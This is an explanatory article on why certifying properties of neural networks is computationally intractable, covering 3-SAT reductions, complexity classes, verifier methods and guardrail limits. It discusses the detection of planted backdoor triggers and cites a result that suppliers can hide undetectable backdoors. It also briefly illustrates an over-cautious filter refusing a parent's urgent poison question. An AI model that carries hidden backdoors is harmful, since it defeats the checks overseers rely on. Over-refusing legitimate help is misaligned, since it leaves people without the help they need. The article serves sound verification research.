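# When certifying a property of a learned model is computationally intractable

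## What certification asks, and what "intractable" means

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Certifying a property of a model means establishing that it meets a stated requirement on every input it may receive. People who oversee aviation and other safety-critical fields have long wanted such guarantees for conventional software, and researchers in neural network verification try to provide them for neural networks, the learned models behind most current AI. The main obstacle they face is computational. For most models in use, no known method can quickly determine in every case whether the model meets a requirement, and there are strong reasons to think that none exists. For some requirements, no method can exist even with unlimited time.

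The question has a standard form. Take a model f, a set X of allowed inputs and a condition P on the output:

> For every input x in X, does the output f(x) satisfy P?

Verifiers are programs that try to answer the certification question. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, they usually check whether X contains a counterexample, an input whose output violates P. If the verifier can show that there is none, the property holds.

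Accuracy is an average over a set of test examples. A model that gets 9,990 of 10,000 examples right has an accuracy of 99.9 percent, but this is weak evidence about how it handles inputs unlike those examples, and even weaker evidence about inputs an adversary searches for. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) observe in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that AI systems can do exceptionally well on benchmarks and still make unsafe predictions at an unacceptable rate in real settings. Certification is stricter because one bad input among billions makes the answer "no", though many uses don't need a standard that strict.

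### Three cases

P is much easier to state precisely in some cases than in others, and the easiest case comes from aviation. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system began as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system then issues the advisory with the lowest score.

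A property of these networks can be written as a few inequalities. One such property covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, its bearing is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, its heading is almost opposite, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This is precise, but it doesn't guarantee "no collisions", because it concerns only the advice. Katz and colleagues left proving that aircraft following the advice would stay apart to future work. They also mention an earlier certification effort that ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, and judge it insufficient as proof. The size of the input space supports their judgment, since an even grid of 1.5 million points over five inputs has only about 17 values along each.

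The second case is a lending model that must not treat similar applicants differently. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) splits an input into ordinary features x and sensitive features s, such as race or gender, and requires f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x and every pair s₁, s₂. This property is as exact as the aircraft property, but it applies to pairs of inputs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) handles the pairs by placing two copies of the network side by side. It also notes that the pairs may lie anywhere in the input space, so checking around a few sample applicants is not enough.

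This definition is exact but narrow, because it counts two people as similar only if they are identical except in the sensitive features. If a postcode carries much the same information as race, a model that relies on the postcode can pass. Nor is a certificate evidence that the model is any good. Zhang and Sun point out that a network with all its weights set to zero gives everyone the same output and is therefore perfectly fair.

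A language-model assistant that must not give dangerous help is the hard case, and the first difficulty is defining P. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, compare several definitions of forbidden outputs. If "forbidden" means containing a phrase from a fixed list, a simple program can check any text exactly in one pass. If it means anything that would lead the reader to a harmful act, the definition is closer to what people care about but much further from anything a program can test. A common compromise, used in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), is to have a second model, a classifier, determine which outputs count as harmful. P is then precise again, but the guarantee applies to what the classifier labels harmful, so it is only as good as those labels.

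### One unit, and one small proof

Much of the theory deals with ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. For inputs 2 and 1 with weights 1 and −1, the arithmetic is

ReLU(2·1 + 1·(−1)) = max(0, 1) = 1.

Swap the two inputs and the sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0.

That unit belongs to a toy network with three ReLU units in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the property is that the output stays above −1 whenever both inputs are between 1 and 2. The proof takes one line, even though there are infinitely many such inputs. The output is a sum of two ReLU values with positive weights, and ReLU values are never negative, so the output is never negative. Large networks rarely have such short proofs. Their weights have mixed signs, and each unit may be on (passing its sum along) or off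 (outputting zero) depending on the input. Each of the aircraft networks has 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, and a proof has to account for all of them.

### What a verifier can get wrong

A verifier takes a model and a property and answers "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Set against the truth, that gives six outcomes.

| Verdict | The property is true | The property is false |
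|---|---|---|
| "holds" | Correct | Missed violation |
| "violated" | False alarm | Correct |
| "unknown" | A true property left unproved | A violation left unfound |

A verifier is sound if it answers "holds" only when the property is true (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "holds" or "violated" and never "unknown". Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete.

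False alarms are the easiest error to deal with, since anyone can ask to see the counterexample. In the field's annual competition, when two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that answered "violated" (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. A developer who wants a product approved has rather different incentives.

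In practice, verifiers often return "unknown". Zhang and Sun cite an earlier study by Biswas and Rajan in which a fairness verifier examined 25 classifiers and proved none of them fair. It found violations in 19 and reached no decision on the other 6, which may be fair or unfair.

### The complexity classes in plain words

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with their size. Here the size is roughly the number of weights in the model plus the length of the property's description.

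The class P contains the questions that some method can answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. If that power is three, doubling the size of the network multiplies the work by eight, which is a large but manageable increase. A method that tries every on-off pattern of the network's units doubles its work with each added unit, so faster computers help little.

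NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that can be checked quickly, even if it took a long time to find. "Does this network have a counterexample?" is one of these questions. The evidence can be the counterexample itself, which anyone can check by running the network on it and looking at the output. But Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that this argument, as Katz and colleagues first gave it, put no limit on how many digits the input might need. They fixed this by using a list of which units are on and which are off as the evidence instead. The list takes one bit per unit, and linear programming, a standard fast method, can check whether any counterexample matches it.

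coNP is the reverse: the questions whose "no" has short, quickly checked evidence. "Does the property hold for every input?" belongs here, because a counterexample is exactly that evidence.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems in scheduling, logic and design, where decades of effort have found none. Finding counterexamples in ReLU networks is NP-hard and also lies in NP, so it is NP-complete, and the "for every input" version is coNP-complete. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) puts the fairness property of the lending case in the same class.

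Undecidable questions are harder still, because no algorithm can always stop with the right answer. The classic example is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever finish running. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that certification is undecidable even for networks four units wide when each output becomes the next input and the number of rounds is unlimited. With a single pass, certification of the same networks is NP-complete.

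This problem can also arise for an assistant. Amer and colleagues prove that no filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if "forbidden" depends on what the text leads an idealised reader to do. They make two strong assumptions: the reader carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and the language model can produce any text. They note that the theorem is not about persuading people, and that a model with a length limit has only finitely many outputs, so an exact filter for it exists in principle. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of perfect filtering for rules about meaning or effect, but it doesn't set a minimum for a filter's average error rate.

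### Refuting is cheap, proving is not

One counterexample refutes a property, and checking it takes one run of the model. When a property is true, no known kind of evidence for it is always comparably short. If one existed for ReLU networks, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Isac and colleagues had a verifier write out its proofs for the aircraft networks so that a separate, simpler program could check them. Each proof splits the problem into cases. For each case, and for many intermediate steps, it gives a list of multipliers that combines the network's equations into a bound or a contradiction. The average proof contained 302,021 such lists, which they reduced to about 53,000 by removing steps that the conclusion did not need. These networks have 300 units, which is very small by current standards. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based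 Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the size of such a proof can grow exponentially with the number of units in the worst case.

A counterexample is easy to check only if P is easy to evaluate. Comparing five scores or two loan decisions is quick, but deciding whether a page of chemistry amounts to dangerous help may require an expert and some debate, in which case even a counterexample is open to dispute.

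"Intractable" describes how the work grows in the worst case, and many individual networks are easy to certify, including the toy network above. The term also rests on the unproved belief that P ≠ NP. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Two papers refuted it that month. The new methods are still slower than polynomial, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is more than any computer will ever store. The refutation is important for theory but has so far made almost no difference to certifying networks.

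### Which guarantee to give up

A verifier that was sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, so no such verifier can exist unless P equals NP. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states the same three-way conflict for the far broader task of verifying that an AI system is aligned, but the argument above is enough for ReLU networks. An overseer who wants a rule for all models has to give up soundness, completeness or speed, and that choice determines who bears the consequences.

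If a method is slow, the developer spends more computing time, waits longer, and may have to keep the model small enough for a proof to finish. If a method is incomplete, it will return "unknown" for some models that do satisfy the property. If the overseer treats "unknown" as a refusal, the developer loses a good product and its users lose the service. If the overseer treats it as a pass, the risk shifts to the people affected by the model's decisions. An unsound method puts the same people at risk, such as the crew of the other aircraft or the loan applicant, who had no say in how the model was tested.

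Caution can also harm people. Under the assumptions of Amer and colleagues, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones, some of which may be warnings or remedies. For example, an assistant that refuses every question about poisons will refuse a parent whose child has just swallowed one. Amer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the rule has to choose which errors to accept, and should be open about that choice.

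## Why exact verification is intractable, and what the proofs leave open

An overseer has to give up soundness, completeness or speed because a ReLU network can encode logic problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The usual example is 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. A simple procedure turns any formula into a network and a property that the network satisfies exactly when the formula has no solution. Anyone with a fast verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

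### A formula turned into a network

Wurm gives a version of the recipe that is small enough to work through by hand. Take three variables and two clauses:

> (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. But inputs can also take other values, such as 0.4 or −7, so the construction must work for those too.

The first layer measures how close each variable is to true and how close it is to false, with two units for each measurement:

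> true(a) = 2·ReLU(a − ½) − 2·ReLU(a − 1)
>
> false(a) = 2·ReLU(½ − a) − 2·ReLU(−a)

The value true(a) is 0 for a ≤ ½, then rises linearly to 1 at a = 1 and stays there. The value false(a) is 1 for a ≤ 0, then falls linearly to 0 at a = ½ and stays there. At most one of the two is above 0 for any a, and both are 0 at a = ½.

For each clause, the network then adds up the values of the three parts. The sum for the second clause is s = false(a) + false(b) + true(c). Two more units clamp this sum at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). Without the clamp, a clause with three true parts would score 3 and could offset two failed clauses in the total. A final unit adds up the clause scores, so on true-or-false inputs the output is the number of satisfied clauses.

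| Inputs a, b, c | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 (the sum is 2, clamped) | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 (the sum is 2, clamped) | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Rounding every input above ½ to 1 and every other input to 0 cannot lower the output, because any part of a clause that scored above 0 before rounding scores 1 afterward. In the last row, the rounded inputs are 1, 0, 0, and the output rises from 1.4 to 2. The highest output over all real inputs is therefore the same as the highest over the eight true-or-false ones.

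The property "the output stays below 2" is false for this formula, and the counterexample 1, 0, 0 is also a solution of the formula. The property holds for (a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a), which has no solution. Since true(a) and false(a) are never both above 0, one of the clauses always scores 0, so the output never exceeds 1. In general, the output for a formula with m clauses reaches m if the formula has a solution and never rises above m − 1 if it has none.

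The network uses four units per variable, two per clause and one for the output, which makes 17 for this example. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible assignments, but its network needs only 1,261 units, about four times as many as one of the aircraft networks. The translation has to be this compact for the argument to work, because if the network were exponentially larger than the formula, even a fast verifier would take too long to be useful for 3-SAT.

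### The first proofs and their repair

Katz and colleagues published a reduction of this kind in 2017, along with their verifier. To keep inputs close to 0 or 1, they added a gadget to each input x that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for some small number ε. They required the gadget's output to lie between 0 and ε, intending this to admit only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. But at x = ½ both terms are 0, so ½ passes as well. Sälzer and Lange pointed out the flaw and repaired it, and Katz and colleagues also corrected this step in a later version. One repair that works is to require an output of exactly ε, which only 0 and 1 produce among inputs from 0 to 1. Wurm's network avoids the problem because rounding never lowers its output.

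Sälzer and Lange accepted the result itself and strengthened it. Verification stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It also stays hard if every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on great depth or finely tuned weights.

The difficulty of verification depends on how many units can switch between on and off. Sälzer and Lange show that verification takes polynomial time if that number has a fixed limit, because a verifier can then try every on-off pattern and solve one linear program for each. Ten units give 1,024 patterns, which a verifier can easily check.

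### Some properties are harder than others

With small additions, the same network can also be used to prove hardness for properties that look quite different. Subtracting m − 1 from its output and applying ReLU gives a function g that is 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution and reaches 1 if it has one. A new network takes an extra input t between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(g − t). If g is always 0, so is this output, but if g reaches 1 somewhere, raising t from 0 to 1 at that point lowers the output from 1 to 0. The output is therefore monotone in t, meaning that it never falls as t rises, exactly when the formula has no solution. Regulators impose rules of this type on credit scores, requiring that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises.

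Wurm sorts a range of such properties by difficulty. The table gives the results for ReLU networks.

| What the overseer asks | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: does the classification stay the same for all inputs near a given one? | for all inputs | coNP-complete |
| Monotonicity: does the score never fall when a chosen input rises? | for all pairs of inputs | coNP-complete |
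| Counterfactual fairness: does the decision stay the same when only a protected attribute changes? | for all inputs | coNP-complete |
| Hidden trigger: does one patch force the same classification on every input? | there exists a patch such that, for all inputs | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher |
| Weight faults: can small errors in the stored weights lead to an unsafe output? | there exist weights and an input | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

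The hidden trigger is one level higher because of the order of "there exists" and "for all". "For every image there is a patch that fools the classifier" allows a different patch for each image, while "there is a patch that fools the classifier on every image" requires a single patch that always works, which is what an attacker plants as a backdoor.

Robustness is a claim about all inputs, so one counterexample refutes it. Showing that a trigger exists requires both producing the patch and checking that it works on every image, and that check is itself coNP-complete. Each switch between "there exists" and "for all" adds another layer of checking, and the resulting complexity classes form the polynomial hierarchy. Repeating the same quantifier adds no layer, because "for all x and for all y" just means "for all pairs". Monotonicity is therefore no harder than robustness, even though it compares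 two inputs.

The extra level makes the problem harder in practice. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels with 256 shades of grey has 256⁹ possible values, about 4.7 × 10²¹, which is too many to check one at a time even with a perfect robustness verifier that answered instantly. Wurm proves that no polynomial number of calls to such a verifier, however well chosen, can settle the question in every case unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which would be very surprising.

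This result covers patches whose values come from a finite list. If patch values can be any real number, the proof fails, because an attacker can set an input to exactly ½, which makes a variable neither true nor false. It is not known whether the real-valued problem is equally hard. Wurm suggests that the same loophole may also explain why detectors that search over continuous values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. This is plausible, but Wurm offers no experiment to support it.

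In all the earlier questions the weights are known constants, so once a verifier fixes which units are on, the remaining problem is linear. Weight faults, which can come from radiation, a deliberate attack or an imprecise analogue chip, make the weights unknown too. The network then multiplies one unknown by another, and the equations become polynomial. Deciding whether such equations have a solution in real numbers is the standard problem of the existential theory of the reals, a complexity class that contains NP and is probably larger.

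Letting the weights vary makes verification much harder, even for the simplest networks. If units only pass their sums along, with no ReLU, the usual verification questions take polynomial time. If the weights can also vary, verifying the same networks becomes complete for the existential theory of the reals. The problem remains hard even when the permitted error shrinks with the size of the network. The proof requires the network to use some stored weights in two places, as image-recognition networks often do. The complexity is unknown for a fault in a single weight.

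These results assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, whereas computers work with a fixed number of digits. Verification can still be hard at fixed precision, even though there are only finitely many inputs. Wurm reports a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in such arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the requirement is written in a language of operations on bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

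### Apparent escapes

Exact verification of every network is intractable. Several problems that seem slightly easier, and would still be useful to solve, are just as hard in the worst case.

**A smaller input region.** Robustness checks usually look only at a tiny neighbourhood around a test input, so perhaps they avoid the problem. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that they don't. Their reduction starts from a graph whose edges carry positive and negative weights. The question is whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges running between the groups have a total weight above 0. Give each node i an input xᵢ and let the network compute

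> the sum, over all edges, of weight × (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)).

The bracket equals the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. If the nodes in one group have the input 1 and the rest have 0, the output is the total weight between the groups. The network has no biases, so halving every input halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points arbitrarily close to zero, and adding biases can move those points to any chosen location. A neighbourhood of any size thus contains the whole problem, so the hardness comes from the network rather than from the region the verifier has to search.

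A regulator might accept an estimate of a model's maximum risk score that is within a factor of ten. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2025), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, rule out polynomial-time approximation within any constant factor, assuming P ≠ NP. The function g above shows why. Its maximum is 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. An estimate within a factor of ten must be positive in the first case and 0 in the second, so it reveals whether the formula has a solution. Allowing a fixed absolute error doesn't help either, because multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the gap between the two cases much larger than the error.

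A method can still produce an upper bound that is always correct, as long as the bound is allowed to be any distance above the true maximum. If the bound is below the regulator's limit, the model passes. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Verifiers that may answer "unknown" work this way.

**Random noise on the weights.** Another hope is that hard networks are rare because they need many weights to match exactly, so a little random noise would remove the difficulty. This is plausible because noise has a similar effect on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The method is slow on some specially built problems, but its expected running time becomes polynomial when noise is added to them, which helps explain why it works so well in practice.

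*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding random noise to a network's parameters gives no general guarantee that exact verification becomes tractable. The argument starts from Håstad's result that it is NP-hard to distinguish a satisfiable 3-SAT formula from one in which no assignment satisfies more than 90 percent of the clauses. It uses a one-hidden-layer network whose maximum output is a third of the largest number of the formula's clauses that any assignment satisfies. With 600 clauses, this maximum is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second. A threshold of 190 therefore leaves a margin of at least 10 on either side, and this margin grows in proportion to the number of clauses.

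The noise also adds up as the network grows, but it stays within the margin if its level is low enough. Soltanalian uses normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, on weights between −1 and 1. The chance that this noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses, which is below 0.04 percent for the smallest formulas in the proof. A verifier that was always right and ran in polynomial expected time on such noisy networks would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, and few researchers believe such a method exists.

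Noise does make a difference to some hard networks. In one of Soltanalian's experiments, the network grew but only one block of the formula contained a contradiction, so the margin stayed fixed. The noise at which the proof's guarantee held in half the trials fell from about 0.00115 for one block to 0.0000085 for 128. When every block contained a contradiction, this noise level barely changed. The hope is therefore justified for fragile networks, but not for all networks.

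Having few inputs can limit how many cases a verifier must check. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, so a verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program in each. For a network with d inputs and ℓ layers (counting the output layer), each at most n units wide, the number of regions is at most about n raised to the power (ℓ − 1)d, which is polynomial in n if d and ℓ are fixed. But for an aircraft network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the bound is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹. This is far below the 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, though it is still too large to guarantee a practical running time.

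A verification algorithm for a network with n units would be much more useful if the number of inputs affected only a multiplier in front of a fixed power of n. With 1,000 units and ten inputs, 2¹⁰ × n³ is about 10¹² steps, while n¹⁰ is 10³⁰. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that an algorithm whose power of n stays fixed as inputs are added is very unlikely, even for one hidden layer. They start from a puzzle in which each person wears one of k colours, and the task is to decide whether one person of each colour can be chosen so that all k know each other. They turn the puzzle into a ReLU network with k inputs, one for each colour. With five colours, the network's maximum output is 15 if such a group exists (five people plus ten pairs who know each other) and at most 14 if not. Complexity theorists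 have strong reasons to think that no such algorithm solves this puzzle, so none is likely for verification either.

The same paper shows that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow. Reducing the number of inputs reliably helps only if the network is also shallow.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-hardness doesn't establish whether a problem's fastest algorithm needs 2ⁿ steps or only slightly more than polynomial time. To prove sharper limits, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

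OpenAI announced the first of the two refutations on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives the second, which an internal model found without human input. Both results come with computer-checked proofs. Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's running time is at most a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). Divided by n, this bound shrinks towards 0 as n grows, though extremely slowly, so the running time eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every fixed c > 0.

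Some statements about neural networks lose their support as a result. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues describes listing all the linear regions as "essentially optimal", which assumes the hypothesis that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under that hypothesis, finding a group of k mutual acquaintances among n people takes about n^k steps, and a reduction extends this lower bound to networks with k inputs. Without the hypothesis, the argument no longer establishes that enumeration is the best possible method. The 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues used the same assumption to argue that a 2ᵐ-step method is close to optimal for deciding whether a layer of m units ever gives two different inputs the same output, so that argument also fails.

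Fortnow points out that the consequences of the hypothesis could still be true even if the hypothesis is false. Enumeration may well be close to optimal for some other reason, but nobody has yet shown that it is or found a much better method for all networks.

The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect the hardness results. The translation from 3-SAT into a network is still valid, so verification is still NP-hard, and whether P equals NP is still open. The limits on approximation depend on P ≠ NP, and Soltanalian's theorem depends on the assumption that randomised methods can't solve all of NP quickly. The evidence against a fast algorithm for networks with few inputs is now somewhat weaker, because the hypothesis would have ruled one out, but its failure doesn't provide such an algorithm.

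The new 3-SAT algorithms are also unlikely to produce faster verifiers. The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a network, but using these algorithms for verification requires translating a network into a formula. That means encoding the network's arithmetic in true-or-false variables, which may take many variables for each unit. Fortnow notes the same obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, where the known translations into 3-SAT add so many variables that they cancel the algorithm's gain.

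Even on 3-SAT itself, the gain from OpenAI's algorithm is as theoretical as the gain from Anthropic's. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version with the headline running time is an exhaustive search on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any formula a computer could store.

### What worst-case hardness does not say

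NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how hard any single network is to verify. When a regulator has one model and one property to check, the question has one fixed answer, and the regulator can't predict from the theorem how long a verifier will take to find it.

Most of the networks in these proofs also differ from deployed ones. Researchers constructed them by hand to encode a formula or a graph, rather than training them to fit data. Soltanalian says the noise theorem doesn't predict how long verifiers take on trained networks. The theorem still allows for fast methods when a network is monotone, has few inputs, or leaves only a few units undecided, and training may create margins that make verification easier.

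Undecided units are probably the most important of these in practice. A unit is undecided if some allowed inputs turn it on and others turn it off. Suppose a property of an aircraft network covers such a narrow range of inputs that 280 of the 300 units are always on or always off. The remaining 20 allow 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million linear programs, which an ordinary computer can solve. A small input region can therefore make verification much easier for many real networks, although it guarantees nothing in the worst case.

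The difficulty of 3-SAT also varies widely in practice. Programs routinely solve formulas from circuit design with hundreds of thousands of variables, but they fail on some specially built formulas with a few hundred. A good program would easily solve most formulas with 100 variables, the number in the formula behind the 1,261-unit network. Neither the size of a problem alone nor the fact that it belongs to an NP-hard class is a good guide to how hard it is to solve.

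Developers also have some control over how hard their models are to check. For example, Wurm points to networks that are monotone by construction, where inspecting the design replaces a coNP-complete test. But Wurm also cites Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Optimism about typical networks is therefore reasonable when a developer wants the model to pass an honest check, but much less so when the supplier wants to hide something.

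A developer can't justify leaving a particular network unchecked by telling a regulator that verification is NP-hard, because that result is about networks in general. A record of which verifiers the developer ran, on which properties, for how long, and where they failed to reach an answer would be a better reason.

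## Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

Nearly all practical verifiers start by computing a proven upper bound on a network's output, which may be higher than the true maximum. They differ mainly in how tight their bounds are and in whether they do more computation or answer "unknown" when a bound is too loose to prove the property.

### Three bounds on one network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

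> y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The true maximum of y is 2, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound y. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, one layer at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU value lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic ignores that the two sums depend on the same inputs. The first sum reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1, so they can't both be 2.

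Linear bounds preserve this connection. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Using this for both units gives

> y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x₂ cancels out, so the bound improves from 4 to 3. It is still too high because the line lies above ReLU except at its two ends. At z = 0, for instance, ReLU is 0 and the line is at 1.

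A verifier can get the exact answer by splitting each unit into two cases by the sign of its sum. Once the sign is fixed for every unit, the network is linear, and linear programming finds the highest value.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y is equal to | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2x₁ | 2 |
| 0 or more | 0 or less | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| 0 or less | 0 or more | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| 0 or less | 0 or less | 0 | 0 |

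The next table compares the three methods on three properties, all of which are true.

| Property | Intervals (bound 4) | Linear bounds (bound 3) | Splitting (bound 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 3.5 | unknown | holds | holds |
| y ≤ 3 | unknown | holds | holds |
| y ≤ 2.5 | unknown | unknown | holds |

None of these bounds can refute a property by itself. The property y ≤ 1.5 is false, but a bound of 3 doesn't identify an input that violates it. Verifiers therefore also search for counterexamples, usually by changing the input step by step in the direction that raises the output fastest. Here the search soon reaches a corner such as (1, 1), where y = 2.

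### The cost of undecided units

Two undecided units give four cases, and k undecided units can give 2ᵏ. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) notes that this growth limits the size of network that exact methods can handle.

A unit that stays on or stays off across the whole input region adds no error to the linear method's bound. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Both sums then lie between 0.4 and 0.8, so both units are always on and y = 2x₁. The linear method finds the exact maximum, 1.4, without splitting, while the interval method still gives an upper bound of 1.6.

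Branch and bound combines the two ideas by splitting only where the linear bound fails. To prove y ≤ 2.5, it first bounds y over the whole region and gets 3, which is too high, so it splits the first unit. If the first unit is off, the other contributes at most 2, and this branch is finished. If the first unit is on, the bound is still 3, so the second unit needs splitting too. Both resulting cases have a maximum of 2, so the proof takes three cases instead of four.

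The saving is modest here but can be much greater in larger networks. When Katz and colleagues proved one property on 41 of the aircraft networks, the search went 47 splits deep on average. A complete tree of that depth has 2⁴⁷ branches, about 140 trillion, but the verifier made about 37,000 splits per network. They found that splitting about a tenth of the units often determined the rest.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the square of allowed inputs into four quarters lowers the linear bound on y to 2.5, just enough to prove the third property. Finer cuts bring the bound closer to 2 but never reach it, because the piece containing the corner (1, 1) always has points on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, which leaves the second unit undecided. Splitting works well for an aircraft network with five inputs but is infeasible for a small colour image with 3,072, unless only a few of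 them can change.

### The methods in current use

Current tools combine these ideas in different ways. The winner of the field's annual competition, α,β-CROWN, belongs to a family of methods named after CROWN, a 2018 algorithm for linear bounds. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each undecided unit with straight lines until only the inputs are left. If a unit's sum z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, the upper line is

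> ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1. The best choice depends on the property, so α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can. β-CROWN also uses the information gained from splitting, so the bounds for a branch in which a unit is on take that into account throughout the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools all run linear bounds of this kind on graphics processors, which can handle many branches at once.

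Zonotopes are also common, and the tools CORA and PyRAT use them. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so it keeps track of how quantities that depend on the same input are related. For each undecided unit, it adds a new unknown to cover the approximation error. In the small network, the usual zonotope gives y an upper bound of 3, the same as the linear method. Its lower bound is −1, although y is never negative and plain intervals give 0. A more elaborate method can thus give a looser upper or lower bound than a simpler one, and many tools use several methods.

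SuperSimple, a baseline entry in the 2026 competition, gives a rough measure of how much splitting adds. It looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branch and bound. It refuted 1,007 properties and proved 544, while the winner refuted 1,182 and proved 1,982. Simple tools already find most of the violations that advanced ones do, so the extra machinery mainly helps with proofs.

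### The limit on bounding one unit at a time

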